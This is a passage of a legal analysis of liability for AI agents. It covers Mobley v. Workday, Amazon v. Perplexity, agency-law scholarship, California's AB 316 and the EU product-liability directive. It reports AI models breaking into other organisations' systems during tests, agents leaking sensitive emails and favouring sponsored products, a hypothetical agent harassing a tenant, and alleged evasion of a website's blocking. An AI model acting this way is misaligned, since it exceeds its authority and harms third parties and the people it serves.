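She then applied a test from other federal appeals courts, under which an outside company counts as an employer if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions, and it made no difference to her that Workday performed them with software. In a 1982 case about a benefits administrator whose tables gave men higher pensions than women, the judges had considered only what the employer delegated, not whether people or machines did the calculations. Lin worried that an exception for software would let employers delegate every decision about hiring, pay and firing to another company's algorithm, leaving workers with little recourse.

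Most software suppliers remain outside the rule. Lin's examples, including one from a later ruling in the same case, put the line here:

| What the company supplies | What the employer does with it | Is the company the employer's agent? |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet program | Sorts applicants by birth date and drops everyone over 40 | No |
| An email service | Sends out rejections | No |
| Screening software that applies only criteria the employer selected | Selects the criteria | No |
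| Screening software that uses AI to recommend some applicants and reject others | Lets it do the first round of screening | Yes, on the facts Mobley alleged |

The software in the last row is "participating in the decision-making process", in Lin's words, while the software in the other rows carries out choices the employer has already made. The same distinction separated the swindlers' choices from Uniswap's code, but here it went against the developer.

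The legal agent in the last row is Workday. The software is the tool it uses to do the job, as the mortality tables were for the benefits administrator. Lin referred once to "an automated agent", but she held that the company fell within the statutory definition, so her ruling is consistent with the Restatement's comment about instruments. Because a company can agree to act for an employer, be sued and pay damages, she did not need to decide whether a program can.

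Lin's test is looser than the common-law definition in one respect. The Restatement requires the principal to have a right of control, whereas Lin treated the customers' lack of tight control as a reason to let Mobley sue Workday. These are compatible if customers can tell Workday what to do without knowing how its software does it, as most people do with their lawyers. Workday's best factual argument is that customers switch its features on and off, configure them and may ignore the results. That control would tend to make Workday look more like an agent at common law, but it helps Workday under Lin's test because it suggests that the customers never gave up the decision.

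To show why the agency theory was necessary, Lin imagined a vendor that secretly built its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers that unknowingly used it would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without agency liability the vendor would not be liable either. This is a good argument about intentional discrimination, but Lin dismissed those claims. The gap in liability is smaller for the disparate impact claims that survived, because an employer can be liable for the disparate impact of software it chose to use even if it didn't know of the bias. The gap is still large in practice, because an applicant who sees one rejection from each of 100 employers has no useful evidence against any of them, and only the vendor can see the pattern.

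Mobley's other theories failed. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because it screened applicants who had found the jobs themselves. Mobley also accused Workday of aiding and abetting its customers' discrimination under California law, but he didn't say which employers discriminated or how Workday knew of it. As in the suits against Twitter and Uniswap, the plaintiff couldn't show the knowledge required to hold the company liable as an accomplice. The claim that treated the screening as Workday's own conduct didn't require that knowledge.

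### A nationwide group of older applicants

Four more applicants over 40 joined Mobley, and in May 2025 Lin allowed them to notify other applicants of the case. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over nationwide who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". A collective action includes only those who choose to join. Workday objected that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period and that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had occurred, was no reason to keep its victims from hearing about the case.

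Workday also said that nobody could belong to the group because the company did not recommend applicants. But its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation. Under her definition, an applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

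Under this definition, an employer's final say does not excuse Workday. Lin placed the injury at the point when the software put older applicants on an unequal footing. The recruiter's later decision, which Workday would call an intervening act in a tort case, cannot undo that injury. The injury is enough for a court to order Workday to stop, but an applicant who wants damages may have to show more, including that he was qualified for the job.

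Mobley also alleges that one Workday tool can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday said at the hearing that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI. If Mobley is right, the preference came from the employer, but nobody there wrote it down or selected it as a rule, so Lin's exception for criteria "specifically selected by the employer" would not cover it. She left open whether Workday could later show that any bias came mainly from its customers.

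The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these statutes, backed Mobley in a brief, but the federal government's position changed while the case was pending. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order does not prevent private plaintiffs like Mobley from suing.

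### The rulings of 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that only existing employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute, HR Dive reported. Workday had pointed out that Congress considered amending the statute to cover applicants but did not. Employment lawyer Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such arguments "sketchy" and thinks the ruling changed little. That seems too dismissive, because two other federal appeals courts, sitting with all their judges, have held that applicants cannot bring these claims. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with them, the nationwide age group would lose its claim regardless of what the software did. Workday asked to appeal the point immediately, but Lin refused because a mid-case appeal would not move the case forward, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

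A ruling of 22 June did more to settle Workday's position under California law. Three years earlier, the California Supreme Court had held in *Raines v US Healthworks Medical Group* that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's employment discrimination statute. Workday argued that its liability should still depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin disagreed. Under *Raines*, an agent is liable for its "own engagement" in activities that the statute regulates. The plaintiffs therefore need not prove that any particular employer broke the law, the requirement that defeated the aiding and abetting claim in 2024. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from its Californian headquarters, applicants in other states can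 rely on the statute too.

The court has not yet decided whether the plaintiffs can prove their case as a group. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that each customer configures the disputed features, that two different companies built them, and that there was no evidence its AI had scored most of the 15,000. It also said that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

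That last comparison proves less than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 applicants over 40 and 1,000 younger ones compete for 100 interviews. Without the software, 50 from each group get one. With it, 35 older applicants and 65 younger ones do. Almost every older applicant reports a rejection either way (950 without the software and 965 with it), yet the software has cut their chance of an interview by 30 per cent. To detect this, an expert has to compare interview rates by age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not do so, because the data from the company contained no ages, and offered no opinion on causation. If that is correct, the plaintiffs have a serious gap in their evidence to fill before the hearing on 9 March 2027.

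The example also shows why it matters what counts as the injury. Only 15 of the 1,000 older applicants lost an interview because of the software, and nobody could say which 15. Almost none of the applicants could prove an injury if it had to be a lost job, but all 1,000 were injured if competing on worse terms is enough.

### Whether the software could be the agent

Lin could treat Workday as the agent because it was a company doing a job for employers. When a person hands a task to an AI agent, there may be no company doing the job for them, and scholars disagree about whether the software itself should count as the legal agent.

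Kolt finds the comparison valuable. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months from an investment of $100,000. If the agent were human, a court applying agency law would ask which methods the principal had implicitly ruled out, when the agent should have reported back, whether the agent could pass work to others, and who pays for the harm. Economists have studied the same relationship as a problem of hidden information, since the agent usually knows more than the principal about what it is doing. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work, because pay, monitoring and the threat of punishment suit people and may do little to govern software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

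Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, reject the comparison for current systems for three reasons. First, agency law assumes one principal instructing one agent. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product around it, and the user, who can see little of what the others have done. Second, AI agents fail at a legal agent's duties, which include loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. The paper cites a 2026 test of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and another test in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data after someone other than their owner called the request urgent. Third, software has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it.

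The argument from duties is the weakest of these. An estate agent who takes a bribe from a buyer is still the seller's agent, and the seller can sue him for his disloyalty. The argument about money is much stronger because of the rule about frolics. If a court treated an AI agent as an employee, the person using it might escape liability by showing that it had departed from its assigned work. A cyclist injured by a human driver who does that can still sue the driver, but a cyclist injured by software would have nobody left to sue.

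Air Canada tried something similar after a chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong advice about a fare. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also think that AI agents are fundamentally software and that rules written for people are the wrong way to manage them. They use agency law to identify harms and engineering to prevent them. An AI agent usually buys things or sends messages through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another company's computers. The company can refuse those requests. A pizza chain, for example, can block an order for 1,000 pizzas without determining whether the software had authority to place it. Desai and Riedl add that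 developers should train AI agents to avoid conflicts of interest, a problem they say computer science has neglected, and to explain their actions so that users can correct mistakes. This approach could prevent much harm, but it doesn't settle whom a victim can sue when harm occurs anyway.

Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law currently has no adequate way to deal with the developers of AI agents. An agent seems to serve its user, but the company that designed it has a persistent, extensive and largely hidden influence over what it does, though not complete control. Lee calls such developers "shadow principals". Unlike Desai and Riedl, she would adapt the law's existing tools to AI agents.

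Her idea reverses the roles in *Mobley*, where the developer is the agent and its customers are the principals. It works best when the harm comes from something the developer wanted. If a travel assistant books a user into an expensive hotel because its developer is paid for the booking, the developer looks very much like a second principal whose instructions the assistant followed over the user's. The idea is less helpful to Ruth, the former tenant whose landlord, Cole, set an AI system to get $1,800 out of her. The developer had shaped how the system pursued goals in general, but it gained nothing from the harassment and had not asked for it. Ruth would have to persuade a court that general influence over a system's methods is enough to make the developer a principal, even though only Cole wanted the money.

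## AI agents acting on a user's instructions: Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, under laws against computer hacking over an assistant that can shop on Amazon's website for Perplexity's customers. Amazon has asked a federal court to treat Perplexity as the one acting when the assistant visits the site. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the customers, not Perplexity, were probably the ones entering Amazon's computers.

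The dispute was entirely about attribution. The judges had to decide whose act it is when a person gives an instruction and software carries it out. Amazon did not accuse Perplexity of carelessly letting its customers do harm, and the customers were only shopping, which is hardly misuse. But the same question would arise if they had asked for something cruel or illegal.

### How the assistant shops

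The facts come from the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Like Google Chrome, it runs on the user's own computer, but it has an optional AI agent, which the judges called the Assistant. Suppose a customer with an Amazon account asks it to find her a cheap desk lamp:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
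2. Perplexity's servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
3. Her browser follows the instructions and asks Amazon's servers for the next page.

Perplexity's servers therefore help to choose each step, but only her browser ever contacts Amazon.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, and repeated this afterwards. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have shown when the Assistant was active and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first managed to block the Assistant. The disagreement also shows a limit of Desai and Riedl's proposal that websites should refuse an AI agent's unwanted requests, since a website can do that only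 if it can tell the agent from a person.

### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and a similar California law. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that makes a defendant stop doing something while the case is pending. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer harm that money can't later repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order.

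To win under the federal statute, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, that it obtained information by doing so, and that the losses came to at least $5,000 in a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

Judge Maxine Chesney thought the case was close but granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Amazon could easily show a loss because its employees had spent many hours building tools to block Comet.

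Chesney's distinction between the user's permission and the website's has a precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in that case that a platform can revoke a company's access even if users willingly gave the company their login details. Chesney's order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the appeals court paused it before then, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

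### "A tool, not a person"

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the facts could be seen as the user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity going in. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to Stockopedia. On 4 August Tung and his two colleagues lifted the injunction, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith whose argument has four steps.

The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person, which includes a company. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person". It therefore cannot be what accesses Amazon, so a court has to identify the person who does.

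The judges next decided whether Perplexity or the customer had accessed Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its machines never connected to Amazon's. The judges held that those activities by themselves did not amount to entry, and that the customer had entered with the Assistant's help. For the technical details, they quoted the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and other groups had joined in support of Perplexity.

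The third step was the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The rule also applies in civil suits under the hacking statute, because the same words define the crime. Smith thought Amazon's reading would stretch a law against break-ins too far. It might also make Perplexity's customers criminals for helping the company break in.

The judges treated the California statute in much the same way. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes somebody else's computer "to be accessed". The judges accepted that its definition of access might be broader, but said that it still focused on the person who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that this person was the user.

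The second step is easier to assess by analogy with a physical shop. If a woman walks through a department store while a friend on the phone tells her which aisle to take, only she has entered the store. This analogy supports Perplexity better than Tung's key does. But the woman can ignore her friend, whereas Comet follows instructions from Perplexity's servers, perhaps while its user isn't watching. Perplexity therefore does more than give advice, even if it never enters the store itself.

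The panel's reasoning on the California statute is less convincing. The friend on the phone has arguably caused the woman to go down a particular aisle, and an event can have more than one cause, as Judge Bloom held when Tesla blamed George McGee entirely for his crash. The panel did not explain why Perplexity's instructions could not be a cause alongside the customer's request. The rule of lenity might have provided an answer, since the California statute is also criminal. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog that welcomes the ruling, also notes that the California statute is the broader of the two.

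The judges also found that Amazon had not met the other requirements for an injunction. Its evidence of harm was that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, along with some security risks, only one of which involved a shopping website. Smith's opinion was a prediction of who would probably win, and it sent the case back to Chesney. On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). On 10 September, the court refused, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

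### What the judges left open

Smith wrote that the panel was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left several matters undecided:

- whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims";
- whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers;
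- how the law should treat more sophisticated agents than the one in the court's files.

A footnote added that Amazon could still restrict access through its terms of service. Amazon can enforce those terms against its own customers, though it may be reluctant to do so. Customers who have accounts are unlikely to be liable for hacking. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that, under *Van Buren*, a person who enters parts of a system she is allowed to enter does not violate the federal computer fraud statute merely by having an improper purpose.

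The reservation about tort claims matters most for people whom an AI agent injures. Ruth, the former tenant whose landlord used a system against her, would not have to prove that anyone accessed a computer. If she argued that the developer was careless to release a system that would harass her for days, her claim would depend on whether the developer should have foreseen that kind of harm, not on whether the messages went out from Cole's laptop or the developer's servers.

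If she argued instead that the harassment was the developer's own act, the developer's lawyers would certainly quote "a tool, not a person", but the phrase would not help them much. Even if software is a tool, a court must still decide who is using it, and Workday's case shows that this can be the company that runs the software. The Singapore judges who compared trading programs to machines likewise still had to decide whose knowledge counted.

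### Which computer made the connection

How much the Assistant decided for itself had almost no effect on the result. Amazon quoted Perplexity's statement that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper" and argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions belonged to Perplexity, whose servers directed it. Perplexity replied that the Assistant was like Apple's Safari browser filling in a buyer's address at checkout, and had no intent beyond what the user told it. The judges thought the Assistant did more than passively collect data, but they decided the case based on where the connection came from.

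Two hypothetical cases show how odd the results could be. In the first, a customer tells her agent to buy a particular lamp and sends it the link. The agent runs in the developer's data centre and opens Amazon's page from there. It has decided almost nothing, but the developer might be liable under the hacking statute because its computers contacted Amazon. In the second, a customer tells an agent running on his laptop to furnish his flat for under $5,000, and it spends a week choosing shops, sellers and 60 pieces of furniture. The agent has made nearly every choice, but the ruling still suggests that the customer accessed each website.

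Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) and another law firm, Ropes & Gray, both say that a more autonomous agent might lead to a different ruling. They may be right about what judges will do, but the opinion gives them only partial support. Apart from its general remarks about advancing technology, it leaves open how much control Perplexity has over the Assistant, which is a different question from how much the Assistant decides without the user.

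An agent's autonomy and its developer's control over it often increase together, because the choices a user leaves open are usually made on the developer's servers. But a developer could sell an agent that makes many decisions on its own, runs entirely on the buyer's computer, and never contacts the developer again. The developer would have no control over that agent after the sale.

The judges' approach is defensible because a law against entering computers has to identify who entered, and engineers can check where a connection came from. A developer can also know the source in advance, which matters when the penalty may be prison. If liability depended on whether an agent had made too many of its own decisions, nobody could say beforehand how many were too many. The drawback is that a company can change who is legally responsible by moving the browser from one computer to another, even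 though the customer and the website would notice no difference. That may be tolerable in a hacking statute, but it would be a poor way to decide who is liable for injuries.

### Earlier disputes about who acts online

The Ninth Circuit had to choose between two imperfect precedents. Power Ventures ran a site that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it caused messages to go out within Facebook to its users' friends, and it continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The judges held the company liable under the hacking statute, but they focused on permission and assumed without discussion that Power was the one accessing Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge declined to extend the statute to a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users, because the extension did not actively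 communicate with Meta's servers.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, added comments to McCarthy's post that refer to two older disputes. One is *Cablevision*, a 2008 Second Circuit case about a cable company's plan to store its subscribers' recordings on its own servers instead of on a box in their homes. Television and film companies argued that Cablevision would be making the copies and infringing their copyright. The court held that the subscriber who pressed the record button made the copy.

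*Cablevision* and *Perplexity* both treat the user as the actor, but for nearly opposite reasons. Cablevision's machines did all the copying, so a test based on whose computer did the work would have made the company the copier. The subscriber counted as the copier because she had chosen the programme and given the command. That reasoning would protect a developer less as its agent became more autonomous. If Cablevision had guessed what each subscriber would enjoy and recorded it unasked, the argument that the subscriber had made the copy would have been much weaker, as TikTok's argument was when its feed chose a video for a child who had not searched for it.

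Goldman's other example is *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), which concerned software for buying concert tickets in bulk. He says the facts remain unclear, but as he understands them, ticket brokers ran the software themselves with RMG's continuing help. For instance, RMG relayed their purchase requests through internet addresses associated with RMG so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of the requests. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman wonders whether, under the reasoning in *Perplexity*, Ticketmaster would have had claims only against the brokers, or whether *RMG* suggests that Amazon could still beat Perplexity under some other law.

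| Case | What the user did | Whose computers did the disputed act | Whom the judges held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ticketmaster v. RMG* | Ran ticket-buying software | Partly RMG's, on Goldman's reading | RMG |
| *Cablevision* | Pressed a record button | The company's | The user, as the one who made the copy |
| *Power Ventures* | Joined a promotion | Power's, as the judges assumed | Power |
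| *BrandTotal* | Installed an extension and browsed as usual | The user's | Not BrandTotal, under the hacking statute |
| *Perplexity* | Gave the Assistant a task | The user's | The user, as the one who accessed Amazon |

Goldman tries to reconcile the cases by suggesting that courts will look closely at what a provider does to help its users, and will treat the provider as the legally relevant actor if it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line". He expects high legal fees and inconsistent results.

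*RMG* gives some idea of where such a line might be. On Goldman's account, RMG itself kept working to get its customers past Ticketmaster's defences, however few decisions its software made. Amazon would have a similar argument if it could prove that Perplexity changed the user-agent string to get round a block. EFF's view that users operate the tool would then be only a partial answer, because users did not decide how the tool would identify itself.

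### When no user asked for the intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their own AI models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026; Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). No customer had asked for this, so the access can't be attributed to a user under the reasoning that protected Perplexity.

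If the software is a tool and cannot itself access a computer, either the company accessed those systems or nobody did. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether a company can be liable under the federal hacking statute when the actor is an autonomous AI agent. The first part of the answer, whether the company accessed the systems, seems fairly easy. A company that chooses the model, sets the task and runs the test has much more control than Perplexity had over a shopper's browser. If the connection came from the company's own computers, that also suggests the company accessed the systems.

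The federal statute requires intentional access and the California statute knowing access, but a model's behaviour does not show what anyone at the company wanted. The judges in *Perplexity* did not have to resolve this difficulty because the customers obviously meant to visit Amazon. Judge John Hinderaker had asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", but the opinion did not answer. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the federal statute would probably prohibit what OpenAI described if a human had done it, but that the lack of an individual operator complicates matters. It also identifies a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do such damage should be a crime. A trading program that had taught itself to spoof would raise the same difficulty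 in establishing intent.

A California court may have to decide some of this. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and other AI software. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." According to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused access to them, and it cites a new state law on the defence that an AI acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state itself sued in November, and that OpenAI complained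 the state seemed to be singling it out.

The nonprofit's suit relies on the statute's language about causing access, which the Ninth Circuit discussed only briefly. The suit is in a state court, which does not have to follow a federal court's reading of a California statute. Even if the court read "cause" broadly, the nonprofit would still have to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which would require evidence of what its staff knew while the test was running.

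Negligence would be simpler in that respect. If a model entered an organisation's systems, the organisation could argue that the developer failed to contain its test, and that the risk of escape was the reason to contain it. The developer could not claim that a user's misuse was a superseding cause, because there was no user. It might be able to share the blame with another company. According to Axios, Anthropic attributed its incidents partly to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. If both businesses had been careless, a jury could divide the fault between them. However, the organisation's losses would probably be the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, so the claim would face the usual difficulty of recovering purely financial loss.

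## Statutes on machine autonomy and intervening acts

When a company runs a model itself and the model breaks into somebody's computers, the company has no user to blame, but it might blame the model. It would argue that nobody should be liable because the software did something nobody had chosen or could have predicted. This is the autonomy defence, the opposite of the mere-tool defence, in which the company argues that the software decided nothing. A California statute has banned the autonomy defence since January 2026. A European directive and a British statute on self-driving cars also limit what a company can blame on its software or its customers. American politicians disagree about whether developers should have more protection or less.

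### Blaming the machine

In 2016 the legal scholar Matthew Scherer raised the possibility that a learning system's behaviour could count as a superseding cause. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* explains the reasoning. A developer trains such a system instead of writing its rules, and the system may go on learning after the sale. Its behaviour then depends partly on experiences the developer never controlled, so a court might find the result too unforeseeable to trace back to the developer.

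As a system becomes more autonomous, the developer's defence that it was a mere tool weakens and the defence that the system acted on its own strengthens. When Cole, the landlord, wrote the threats to Ruth himself, the developer could easily blame him but could not plausibly blame the software. When he typed one instruction and the system tracked down Ruth's sister, the developer could more plausibly say that the system, rather than Cole, had chosen her. If courts accepted each defence where it was strongest, the developer would always have a good one. Cole could also deny choosing the sister, leaving Ruth with a claim against software that has no money.

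An American defendant may plead inconsistent defences, so a developer can argue in one trial both that the system acted autonomously and that the user's misuse was an intervening act. But evidence for one defence usually weakens the other. For example, records showing that the system chose every message are also evidence that Cole did not choose them.

In one of the article's hypotheticals, a racist buys AI software, installs it in a robot butler and teaches it his views, and the robot attacks a Black delivery driver. The developer can blame both the owner's teaching and the robot's judgment. The article predicts that courts will divide the damages, as with other intervening acts.

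The autonomy defence was never very strong under ordinary tort law. Nobody treats a car's brakes as an intervening cause between the manufacturer and a crash, because the manufacturer sold the brakes. Judge Richard Posner similarly argued that a zoo that lets a tiger escape cannot blame the tiger for the mauling. A developer might reply that its model was less predictable than a tiger, but it only has to foresee the general kind of harm, which gets easier with every incident that companies disclose. Since the intrusions of July 2026, no developer can plausibly claim that a break-in by its own model was unforeseeable.

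Unpredictability can still help a developer earlier, when the court decides whether it was careless. A common test compares the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent a $500 million disaster. If the chance of the disaster is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $50,000, so leaving out the safeguard is not careless. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $5 million, and leaving it out is careless. A developer that honestly and reasonably believed the chance was one in 10,000 has a defence without claiming that the machine acted alone.

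### California's AB 316

Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers machine-based systems that vary in autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs. A trading program like Michael Coscia's, which followed fixed rules, may fall outside this definition, but a defendant would have little success arguing that such a program acted autonomously.

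Legislators were acting pre-emptively, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with this argument. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's claim that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that judges would read it as excluding any evidence of how an AI system had behaved. Senators amended it on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*.

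The final version leaves a defendant free to raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to offer evidence that another person or entity was at fault. So a developer can still argue that:

- the same harm would have happened without its system;
- no reasonable company could have foreseen this kind of harm;
- the user deserves most or all of the blame.

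Companies keep substantial defenses. A company can no longer argue that it is not liable because the model acted alone, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did, and much of the evidence would be the same. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted, which seems fair. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told senators that the bill did nothing to make plaintiffs' cases easier to prove.

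The ban may matter most when a jury divides the damages. Suppose a jury found Cole 50 per cent to blame for Ruth's distress, the system 40 per cent and the developer 10 per cent. In California, a defendant pays only its own share of damages for distress, so if the system could be given a share, 40 per cent of Ruth's damages would go unpaid. The statute allows evidence about the fault of another "person or entity". Read together with the ban, those words probably do not include the AI, so the jury would have to divide the whole sum between Cole and the developer.

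AB 316 does not bar the mere-tool defence. If anything, it encourages developers to use it, because the user is now the most obvious person left to blame. The statute also applies to users, so Cole could not defend himself by saying that the system chose Ruth's sister on its own.

In a mid-2026 overview, the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the statute as rejecting the idea that autonomy itself breaks the chain of accountability, but mentions no ruling that applies it. The nonprofit's suit over the intrusion into Hugging Face could be an early test. The statute would stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted alone, but the nonprofit would still have to prove that the company acted knowingly.

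### The European directive on defective products

The European Union has gone further in product cases. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and requires member states to make manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

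The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. Its recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the rules and guide judges in reading them, extend this to AI systems and to software that customers use over the internet, so OpenAI could not avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a "software based service". The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any business, and it does not count information as a product. A chatbot company might therefore argue that a harmful reply is only information, like a passage in an e-book. Its opponent would answer that the defect lies in the software that composed the reply for one particular user. American plaintiffs make much the same argument about design.

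A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, taking account of its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the recitals, this includes some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration or the foreseeable behavior of children. George McGee looking for his phone fits this description well. Terms of use would give the developer little protection, because a warning cannot make a defective product safe and a contract cannot exclude liability to the injured person.

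Deliberate wrongdoing is harder to classify. Another recital describes reasonably foreseeable use as including use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A developer would cite the word "lawful" against Ruth, since Cole's harassment was predictable but presumably illegal. Her best answer is that courts must consider all the circumstances, and that the recitals treat a product as defective when a weakness in its security lets a criminal exploit it. Judges will have to decide whether an AI agent that obeys a harasser has such a weakness.

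The directive also requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. Under its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A manufacturer that blames the product's autonomy is exempt only if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough, and member states can remove the exemption for particular kinds of product.

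A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that protection if the defect comes from software, a software update or a missing safety update within its control. Under the directive, a manufacturer remains in control for as long as it can supply updates. Almost all large AI developers can supply updates to their models, so they could not avoid liability by saying that a model was safe when it was released.

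Article 13 is the most direct answer to the mere-tool defence. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce it. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensatory damages in the Florida Autopilot case, instead of its 33 per cent share, and could have tried to recover some of it from McGee. If McGee had been injured, his carelessness could have reduced Tesla's liability to him.

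The article applies only where the defect helped to cause the damage, so a developer can still argue that a user would have done the same thing with an ordinary email account. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Under the recitals, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to get this presumption. The manufacturer can rebut it.

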